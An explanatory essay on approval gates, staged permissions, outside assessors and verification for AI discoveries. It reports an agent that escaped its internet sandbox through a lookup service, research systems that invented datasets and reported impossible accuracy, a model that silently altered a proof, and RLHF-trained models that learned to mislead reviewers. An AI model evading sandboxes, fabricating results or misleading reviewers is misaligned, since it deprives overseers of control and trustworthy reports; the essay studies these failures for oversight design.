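An unanswered report should never count as approved. Suppose the company gets 200 reports a year and its reviewers leave one in twenty unread at the deadline. If those reports counted as approved, the AI would act on ten discoveries a year that no one had read. These would probably be worse than average, because long and difficult reports are the most likely to go unread. An AI trying to avoid scrutiny could also submit its reports the day before a holiday.

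OpenAI adopted the opposite default for serious security alerts in August 2026. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to prove the alarm false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The same default at the laboratory would sometimes leave a harmless project idle over a weekend, and managers under commercial pressure will dislike that. But they can end the delay by finding another reviewer, and they may not be able to undo what an unreviewed AI did.

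### Verdicts between yes and no

Reviewers who can only approve or refuse must often choose between taking a risk and rejecting a good idea. Yang and colleagues' gate can accept or reject an action, return it for revision or another simulation, defer the decision, or escalate it. When uncertainty is high, they suggest a small trial with fixed limits instead of automatic rejection.

| Verdict | Why the chemist might choose it | What the AI gets back |
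|---|---|---|
| Revise | The report says "ordinary lamps" but gives no brightness or wavelength | Only its allowance for answering questions |
| Simulate again | The heat calculation assumes a small flask, and the plan uses a tank | A simulator, with no equipment |
| Run a bounded pilot | The theory fits the evidence, but nobody has tried more than a few grams | One reactor for ten runs of 5 grams, with a chemist in the room |
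| Defer | An outside laboratory will have its replication in two weeks | Permission to work on other materials |
| Escalate | The theory suggests a route to something toxic | Nothing until specialists have looked |

Their rule for letting an action through is strict:

$$\text{allow } a \iff \min_j \bigl(V_j(a) - \tau_j\bigr) \ge 0$$

Here $V_j(a)$ is the score of action $a$ on check $j$, and $\tau_j$ is the threshold for that check. The action goes ahead only if every score reaches its threshold. A check may be software, a formal constraint or a person's decision, and the thresholds are higher for costly or irreversible actions. This prevents a good score on one check from hiding a bad score on another. Suppose the plan to use the compound in a tank scores 0.99 for correctness, 0.60 for safety from overheating and 0.97 for the AI's recent conduct. The average is just over 0.85, but the plan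 fails if the overheating check requires 0.95.

The gate in *Discovery Foundation Models* evaluates actions, so the reviewers would first have to turn a new belief into a list of the actions it favours. The option to "simulate again" could mislead them, because the simulation may depend on the world model that has just changed. Yang and colleagues warn that an overconfident model can repeatedly favour actions that follow from its own error. The chemist could simulate the same batch with the old and new models, and treat a large disagreement as a reason to run a pilot.

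These arrangements are a proposed design, and there is little evidence about how well the gate works. Yang and colleagues describe a working system, GALILEO, that designs and tests peptides as possible drugs. They use it to show that laboratory results can change an AI's theories, but this doesn't show whether a gate stops dangerous theories.

### Returning the permissions in stages

Yang and colleagues also propose stages for letting an AI use a research method it has learned. The AI first tries the method on archived cases, much like the replay test, and then works in shadow mode, where it makes decisions on new tasks but nobody carries them out. The method may affect real work only after both stages. In the laboratory, chemists would run the night shift for a while and compare their decisions with the AI's.

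How long shadow mode should last depends on how high a rate of unacceptable decisions the chemists need to rule out. If the AI makes an unacceptable decision with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent decisions is $(1-p)^n$. After 300 acceptable decisions in a row, the chemists can rule out a rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, because $0.99^{300}$ is just under 0.05. After 30, they can rule out only rates above about 10%. Even 300 acceptable decisions are weak evidence if the AI can tell that it is in shadow mode, or if the rare situation that matters doesn't come up.

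After that, the operators could return the easily reversible permissions first. The AI might get its simulator and instrument readings back on Monday, run small supervised batches on Wednesday, and regain the purchasing account the week after. Permission to run unattended overnight would come last. The saved copy from before the discovery should stay available throughout. Yang and colleagues would keep the audit records, permission limits and rollback controls out of the AI's reach so that it can't weaken the checks on its own changes.

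### Separating the theorist from the laboratory

The gate needs these controls because a single system both forms theories and acts on them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes separating the two jobs. Its "Scientist AI" has a world model that produces theories to explain data, and a second part that answers questions by weighing those theories. It has no goals of its own and takes no actions. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

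In the laboratory, such a system would receive each night's measurements and report how likely the filler is to be reactive. A separate system would control the robot arms according to written handling rules, so a discovery could affect the arms only if a chemist decided to change those rules.

Bengio also wants to use the Scientist AI as a guard on ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and software would block any action above a set limit. The estimate averages over the competing theories:

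$$P(\text{harm} \mid a) = \sum_i P(\text{theory}_i \mid \text{data})\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, \text{theory}_i)$$

In the version of the example where the filler's reactivity emerges slowly, the probability that it is reactive is only 7% on the fifth night. If leaving a mixture under the lamps has a 20% chance of causing a fire when the filler is reactive and a 0.1% chance when it is inert, the estimated chance of a fire is about 1.5%. A limit of 1% would block the action four nights before the trigger for a 25-point change in belief would activate. The guard has an advantage over the gate because it doesn't have to identify the moment of discovery, but its set of theories must include one in which the filler is dangerous.

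One objection is that an AI that can't do experiments will be a poor theorist. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which choose their own actions, including what to compute and which data to collect, will learn better and sell better than passive ones. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that in science, an experiment can distinguish between two explanations that fit all the existing observations equally well. People could run the experiments that the AI asks for, but if they follow its requests without understanding them, the AI is in effect running the experiments itself.

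The system that acts also makes discoveries. The one that controls the robot arms will see a batch harden early even if nobody has asked it for a theory, so it would need its own gate unless its operators could stop it from learning. Separating discovery from action is probably most useful for reducing the number of systems that need close watching.

GALILEO uses a partial version. Robots automatically synthesise the peptides, check their quality and take images, while people may carry out the more specialised tests that the AI specifies, including experiments on patients' tissue and on live animals. Governments could encourage such designs through liability. Aguirre would impose the heaviest liability on systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and less on capable systems that mostly can't act independently.

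### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a pause that began on 20 September 2026, the nearest thing so far to a full freeze with conditions for restarting. An agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. It found that the service for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to question a public chatbot. It first sent a test question, which returned the answer that the capital of France is Paris, and then sent 18 more.

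OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. The 35-second halt that OpenAI announced in November would have made little difference if nobody had given the order.

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and attack the system further to look for others. The pause ended on 1 October, after the company had added blocks at two independent layers. It restarted training without internet access, but decided not to resume training the model that had got out, even though the reward signal had already penalised the behaviour.

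OpenAI had argued that the run was safe on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and the pause followed once that assumption turned out to be false. An approval for a discovery could likewise list the assumptions it rests on and lapse if one of them fails. For example, the chemist's approval might depend on the reactor room staying dark.

The conditions for lifting restrictions are less clear. Engadget points out that OpenAI has promised no internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't said what those safeguards would be. In July, the company was similarly vague about why it had let staff use its long-running model again. It had replayed old incidents with new safeguards, found that they caught "considerably more" of the misconduct, and judged the misconduct they missed to be minor. It published no pass mark, so outsiders can't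 tell how demanding the test was.

OpenAI also returns permissions to models in stages, with a safety review between them. 日本時事新聞 describes three:

- In research, models work in isolation, because OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.
- In staff use, they get access to the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. OpenAI first tests their alignment and how easily people can monitor them, partly by replaying records of earlier programming sessions.
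- After public release, the company relies more on alignment and on investigating misuse afterwards. Its most capable models also go through outside testing before release.

These stages are a good template for resumption, but a model normally passes through them only once. Under the gate, a released model would need to return to an earlier stage when it makes a serious discovery, and be reviewed again as it advances. OpenAI's arrangements therefore provide a way to stop a model, some conditions for restarting it and a staged return, but no rule that a serious discovery triggers the stop.

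Every research job in which agents use a model must also have an approved "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the work is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, calls such cases an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### Who should give the approval?

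In each of these episodes, OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. The developer is well placed to give approval because its staff know the system and can answer within minutes. But it has a conflict of interest, because it loses money while the AI is idle. The chemist has a smaller conflict of interest if a bonus depends on the coating.

Outside assessors could reduce this conflict of interest. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly object to. Other assessors have less freedom. SecureBio, which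 is reviewing the risks of chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, on narrower terms:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to |
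| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no publication of results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman promised assessors employee-like access in September. Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI broke that promise by controlling so much of what the assessors can see. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but other critics agree. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds their access falls far short of an employee's. He adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what an outside approver would most need to check before an AI resumes independent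 action.

Even generous access doesn't give an assessor the power to grant or refuse approval. METR can publish a damning report about Anthropic, but the announced terms give it no power to keep a model switched off. The developers also choose their assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says assessors should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. That rule is sensible, but an assessor that hopes to be invited back next year still has a reason to be lenient.

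Speed is also a problem for outside approvers. Researchers from METR and another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate OpenAI's July incident, and they had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents. A laboratory can't wait months for someone to negotiate access each time its AI reports a discovery. An outside approver would need people on call and an agreement, signed in advance, about what they may see.

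An internal board could have binding power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and oversees safety decisions at every stage. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* says the committee can halt a release, but the source it checked confirms only that the committee governs safety and security practices. Even if the committee can halt a release, that is a different power from approving a restart inside the company, and a committee that meets occasionally can't rule on every discovery.

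The choice of approver could reasonably depend on how far the consequences could spread. Yang and colleagues recommend stricter controls for changes that affect more of a system, so a temporary script needs less scrutiny than a change to long-term memory or permissions. On that principle, the chemist and a colleague with no stake in the project could approve a pilot with 5 grams of compound. An outside assessor would have to agree before the AI used its theory in other laboratories. A discovery about the AI's own training or controls would go to a board or regulator.

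### What do the rules require?

A government approver would need legal authority, and existing law provides little of it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), override its decisions, and stop it in a safe state. That covers stopping the AI and some of the gate's review, but the article doesn't require the AI to stop by itself when its world model changes, or to stay off until someone approves.

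The article comes closest to requiring approval before action in its rule for remote biometric identification. Users of such a system generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Under this rule, no response has the same effect as a refusal, but only for that individual match.

Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the coating laboratory anyway. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, policing and border control, and finding a cheaper coating doesn't obviously belong among them. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, which include some of the AIs most likely to make discoveries.

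Developers of the largest general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, including assessing and reducing serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes the company's compliance, depends on legal thresholds of this kind. A discovery that a running model writes in its notes doesn't change how much computing power its training used, so it wouldn't move the model over the threshold.

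In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. This accord, too, provides for examination rather than approval. Courts can act after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". Aguirre wants regulators involved earlier, through a licensing system that requires developers of the most capable systems to demonstrate safety before building them.

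The 2024 Beijing statement comes closest to the principle behind the gate. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, agreed on several red lines. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". This is stricter than the gate in one respect, since it calls for AI systems that can't improve themselves alone, whereas the gate partly relies on the AI to report. But the statement isn't binding, and the scientists didn't say whether this red line covers ordinary discoveries. It clearly applies to an AI that finds a better way to train itself, but it may not apply to one that becomes a better chemist by writing a better theory of catalysis in its notes.

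## Can reviewers tell whether a discovery is correct?

Reviewers have to decide whether the AI's discovery is true, and how hard that is depends on the subject. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable language, but only an experiment can show whether the laboratory's filler speeds up a reaction.

### What a computer can check

A *formalisation* is a proof written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking. As *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains, a proof that passes is guaranteed to establish its statement, and nobody has to read it. The kernel has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version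 is unlikely to appear in another.

In November 2026 this kind of checking settled the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the help of Claude and published about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person almost 200 days without sleep to read at one line a second. The Lean community confirmed the proof the day after he released it. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two other independent checking programs accepted it.

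The kernel can't tell whether the statement is the one that mathematicians had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and someone might write it in Lean as:

$$\forall\, a,b,c,n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

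In Lean, $\mathbb{N}$ includes zero. Since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, the statement is false, though it looks right at first glance.

That slip would do little harm, because the kernel would reject any proof of a false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. The code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In around 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reviewer in a hurry could easily assume it did.

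Checking the statement can take a minute or a very long time, and the length of the proof has little to do with it:

| Result | What a person has to check | State of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | That the statement is the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts had vetted | Two comparison tools confirmed the match |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly new and written by AI | Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully |
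| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib | A proposed addition to a public collection |
| Yang–Mills existence | That the formal theory is the one physicists use | Five physicists wrote tests of their own |

A discovery in a new area will usually resemble the last three, because no trusted library will contain definitions of concepts the AI has just introduced.

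### The Yang–Mills review

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and physicists have used it successfully for decades. But they rely on approximations, and nobody had shown that the exact theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. Mathematicians call this the question of whether the theory exists. It is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The other half, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory allows no massless particles.

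OpenAI's models wrote a proof of existence on 9 September 2026 and finished formalising it on 16 October. The company announced the result ten days later without publishing the proof. It gave the material to David Gross, a Nobel laureate who made an important discovery about Yang–Mills theory, and he recruited four other physicists. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) describes one of them, Arthur Jaffe, as a major figure in making such theories mathematically consistent. Another, Michael Douglas, has followed progress on the problem for twenty years and had recently formalised a simpler theory in Lean (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization of QFT*).

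The five committee members had about a million lines of Lean and a 1,147-page explanation in ordinary mathematical prose. To read all the code by 10 November, when they declared themselves satisfied, each would have had to read more than 13,000 lines a day. They didn't need to read it all, because they were checking whether the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. Mint quotes the committee as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page explanation.

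This approach revealed that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was a bit too weak to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Douglas and colleagues concluded that the hard part of reviewing such a result is establishing "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. The proof builds on techniques that the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

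It is easy to write a test that is too weak. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes a public attempt to state all the prize problems formally. Until September 2026, its version of the Yang–Mills problem contained a contradiction, so no theory could have satisfied it. After the repair, a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy the existence part. A proof of that part would pass Lean's kernel, but physicists would learn nothing from it about the strong nuclear force.

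The committee certified that OpenAI had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter particles such as quarks. OpenAI had also announced a theory with quarks and "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the current theory of known particles. On 25 November, the committee published the remaining material it held and marked it as unassessed. So the announcement covered much more than the committee had assessed by then, and anyone who heard only that experts had approved the result could have missed this.

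Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disputes the significance of the certified theorem. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* he complained that the announcement didn't say what "existence" meant. After the code came out, he argued that OpenAI had not solved half of the prize problem. He cites the official description of the problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* by Jaffe and the physicist Edward Witten, which he says rules out "weak existence" proofs unless they also establish properties of the resulting theory, such as the mass gap and the standard axioms.

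A sequence of numbers can illustrate weak existence. The sequence 0.1, 0.9, 0.01, 0.99, 0.001, 0.999 and so on never settles down, but its odd-numbered terms approach 0 and its even-numbered terms approach 1. A general theorem guarantees that any infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 contains an infinite selection of terms that approaches a limit, but it doesn't identify that limit. Mathematicians can use the same sort of argument on a physical theory. They define the theory on a grid of points in space and time, make the grid finer and finer, and show that some selection of these versions of the theory approaches a limit. They still have to find out what the limit is. A reader of Woit's post worried that a theory built this way might turn out to have particles that don't interact at all.

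Woit and the committee disagree about how many properties a theory must have to be called a Yang–Mills theory, not about whether the Lean proof is valid. The committee's stronger tests addressed this question, and one of its members co-wrote the description Woit relies on, so its verdict deserves considerable weight. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". But the same reader of Woit's post had never seen a standard list of tests for Yang–Mills theory, and the committee wrote its own only after it had the submission. For an approval gate, reviewers should ideally agree on such tests before anyone sees the discovery. They will often be unable to, because they won't have written tests for a discovery they didn't expect.

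The review also shows that people can certify a result without understanding how it works. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), believes Lean-checked theorems but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". Such trust may be enough for deciding whether a theorem is true, but it helps a reviewer much less in predicting what an AI could do next with the methods in 1,147 pages that nobody has absorbed.

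### When the proof and the paper differ

A formalisation can be sound without supporting the explanation that comes with it. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved another Millennium problem by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up". OpenAI describes a swirling flow whose central region shrinks and speeds up, so its velocity grows without limit while the energy stays finite. The company published a paper and a Lean proof, and Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

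Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they don't match. One lemma in the paper concerns a function $F$ and the solution $N^{-1}F$ of a differential equation that involves it. The lemma limits the size of the solution in terms of the size of $F$:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\quad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

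The notation $\|F\|_{C^m}$ means the largest value that $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $m$ reaches. The paper controls the solution with four extra derivatives of $F$, but the Lean version needs five, so it is weaker and doesn't verify the paper's lemma. In a second example, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure by a different method.

Bastounis and colleagues trace the mismatch to how AI systems produce formalisations. The system drafts a Lean proof, runs the checker, and revises the draft until the checker accepts it. Nothing in this loop rewards it for keeping the original argument. They demonstrated the effect on the polynomial $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$, which is never negative for $x \ge -1$. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factorised $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because it equals −1 at $x = 0$, where $p(x)$ equals 1. When asked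 to write this proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change, and the code compiled. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the false proof was correct.

None of this casts doubt on the Navier–Stokes theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The paper's version of the lemma may also be true, but it lacks the guarantee that readers thought it had.

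Other mathematicians acknowledge this limit. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), which comes with about 240,000 lines of Lean, states that Lean offers no way to verify that a formal proof corresponds to the written one. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, in general, translating mathematical prose faithfully is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem that no program can solve. Their result concerns the worst case, and the same work shows that careful people can still compare one lemma with another.

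The mismatch matters for approval because an AI can reuse parts of a discovery separately. Suppose an AI saves the paper's lemma in its notes, marked "verified in Lean", and relies on it in a later project. The approval covered the theorem, and the AI is now using something that nobody checked. Reviewers should therefore approve the formal statements and treat the accompanying text as unverified.

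### When only an experiment will do

Formal methods help less with claims about the physical world. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026), a paper with its own Lean proofs, warns that far more than the deductions can go wrong in physics. If the laboratory's AI formalised its theory of the filler, Lean could confirm that the predictions follow from the assumptions, but not that the bottle contains the right compound.

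Anthropic faced a version of this problem in September 2026, when it announced the first discovery from its new molecular biology laboratory, where Claude agents read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test them. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described this pattern before and that it resembled the one that led to the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

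The announcement combined claims that need very different checks. A program can confirm in minutes that the pattern occurs in a database. Checking whether anyone had described it before requires a literature search, and critics pointed to earlier work. Finding out whether the pattern does anything useful requires laboratory experiments that may take years, and the comparison with CRISPR depends almost entirely on their results. One biologist objected in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed.

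Experiments also give probabilities where Lean gives a guarantee. Suppose the coating laboratory's AI proposes 100 theories and ten are true. A typical experiment might confirm 80% of the true theories and, by chance, 5% of the false ones. It would then confirm eight true theories and between four and five false ones, so only 64% of the confirmed theories would be true:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{confirmed}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

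If the chemist requires a second, independent confirmation, the figure rises to about 97%, but the two tests together would reject nearly four of the ten true theories. The result also depends heavily on how good the AI's proposals are. An AI that generates thousands of hypotheses and reports whichever look best could pass along many flukes, even if it ran every experiment honestly.

In *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), independent scientists checked roughly a hundred statements from an AI research agent's reports and judged 79% of them accurate. The figure was about 86% for statements that came directly from data analysis, 82% for those based on the literature, and only 58% for those that interpreted or combined findings, as a new theory does. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the exact figures are out of date. The ordering will probably hold for longer, because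 a reviewer can rerun an analysis but has to argue about an interpretation.

Some errors are invisible in a finished report. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes tests of two AI research systems by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues. They deliberately added noise to a dataset, which made perfect accuracy impossible. One system, Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2, still reported 95% and sometimes 100% accuracy. A reader would have to know about the noise to recognize the 100% as an error. Both systems also seem to have sometimes invented a dataset, run the analysis on it, and written that they had used the original. Shah wants journals to examine the logs and code behind AI-generated papers as well as the text. The gate's reviewers could require this more easily than a journal can, because the operators already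 hold the logs.

### How consistent are expert reviewers?

When no machine can determine whether a discovery is correct, human approval relies on something like peer review. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees to measure how much the outcome depends on the reviewers.

In 2014, two committees reviewing the same 166 conference papers disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers. If they had accepted that share at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so they did better than chance, but not by much. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin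 and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23%. Roughly half of the accepted papers would have been different if another committee had decided.

Those figures probably overstate disagreement about correctness, because a conference committee also judges whether a paper is new and interesting enough, and reasonable people differ about that. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested error detection more directly in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They put nine major errors into medical papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. On average, the reviewers found about three.

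If review panels are inconsistent, a laboratory can improve its chance of approval by resubmitting a refused report. Suppose a flawed report has a 30% chance of getting past any one panel. If the laboratory can take it to three panels, the chance that at least one approves is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. If two panels must both approve, the chance falls to 9%, but a sound report that each panel would pass 80% of the time gets through only 64% of the time. Any refusal should therefore be recorded with the report, so that the next panel can read the reasons.

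AI-written papers have already passed this kind of review. Undark reports that in April 2025, reviewers for an AI conference accepted three of four papers by an AI system called Carl without knowing that an AI had written them. The papers had varying amounts of human help. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial at a conference workshop, where one of three entirely AI-generated papers scored high enough for acceptance. Sakana then withdrew it. Workshops set a lower bar than main conferences, and these papers may have deserved to pass. But AI Scientist-v2 is one of the two systems that Shah's group caught using invented data, and a favourable review of a finished paper would not have shown whether its data were real.

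### Debate as a way to check what people can't

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. The simplest is to have another AI write a critique. OpenAI tried this on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The AI critic found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer of these false bugs than the critic did alone. A reviewer deciding whether to approve an AI's discovery could use a critic in the same way, provided somebody checks the critic.

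Debate tries to solve that last problem by setting two AIs against each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. Applied to the laboratory, it would work like this:

1. The chemist asks whether light from the lamps makes the filler speed up the reaction.
2. One AI argues that it does. The other argues that the heat of the lamps is responsible.
3. The second AI attacks one step in the first one's argument, for example the claim that the lit batches were no warmer than the dark ones.
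4. The first AI defends that step by breaking it into smaller claims, and its opponent picks one of those to attack.
5. They continue until they reach something the chemist can check, such as the temperature of one batch at two in the morning.
6. The chemist checks it and picks a winner. In training, only the winner gets a reward.

The chemist has to examine only the single chain of claims that the debaters disagree about, however large the whole argument is. If each claim rests on ten others and the argument goes six levels deep, it has a million claims at the bottom. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar's argument fails if an honest opponent can break any one of its steps.

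Barnes and Christiano (2020) found a gap in this reasoning and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make an argument so large that it contains a flaw nobody can find. For example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit product of two large primes isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long. If the judge can't follow that test, the dishonest debater can say the number is prime, split the possible factors into ten ranges, and claim that no range contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. If it attacks the wrong range, the dishonest debater wins.

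In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) change the honest debater's job. One AI, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true instead of having to point to the flaw. The prover must then choose an estimate to challenge, and the debate moves to that claim. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't reliably find a wrong estimate, so hiding the flaw from everyone no longer helps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

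The main condition is that the argument be *stable*, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities must not change its conclusion. A conclusion that needs 1,000 independent steps to be right fails this condition. It has a 90% chance of being right if each step has a 99.99% chance, but only a 37% chance if each step has a 99.9% chance, and nobody can estimate probabilities that finely. Long mathematical proofs have this form, but this matters less because Lean can check them. Scientific arguments are often sturdier because several lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and debate may be most useful there.

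Experiments with human judges are fairly encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while two AIs that had read it argued for different answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims, including claims about COVID-19. Judges who heard a debate were about 10 percentage points more accurate than those who heard from a single AI adviser. The gain was about 15 points for people who started with mainstream views and 5 for sceptics.

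The judges in the story experiment lacked information, but they could have answered the questions after half an hour with the text. A tool also confirmed which of the debaters' quotations were real. A chemist who reviews a new theory of catalysis has all the instrument records but may still not understand the argument. Nobody has shown that debate works as well when the judge lacks that understanding. Still, the confirmed quotations suggest that debaters in an approval review should have to cite records that the chemist can look up.

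### Work that aims to convince the reviewer

All these methods depend on a person's verdict, and training can teach a model to get approval without being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of rewarding answers that people approve of. The models became no better at the tasks, but people who had a few minutes to judge each answer approved more of their answers. The share of wrong answers that people marked as correct rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. Without being told to deceive anyone, one model learned to back wrong answers with invented evidence, and another learned to write tangled programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

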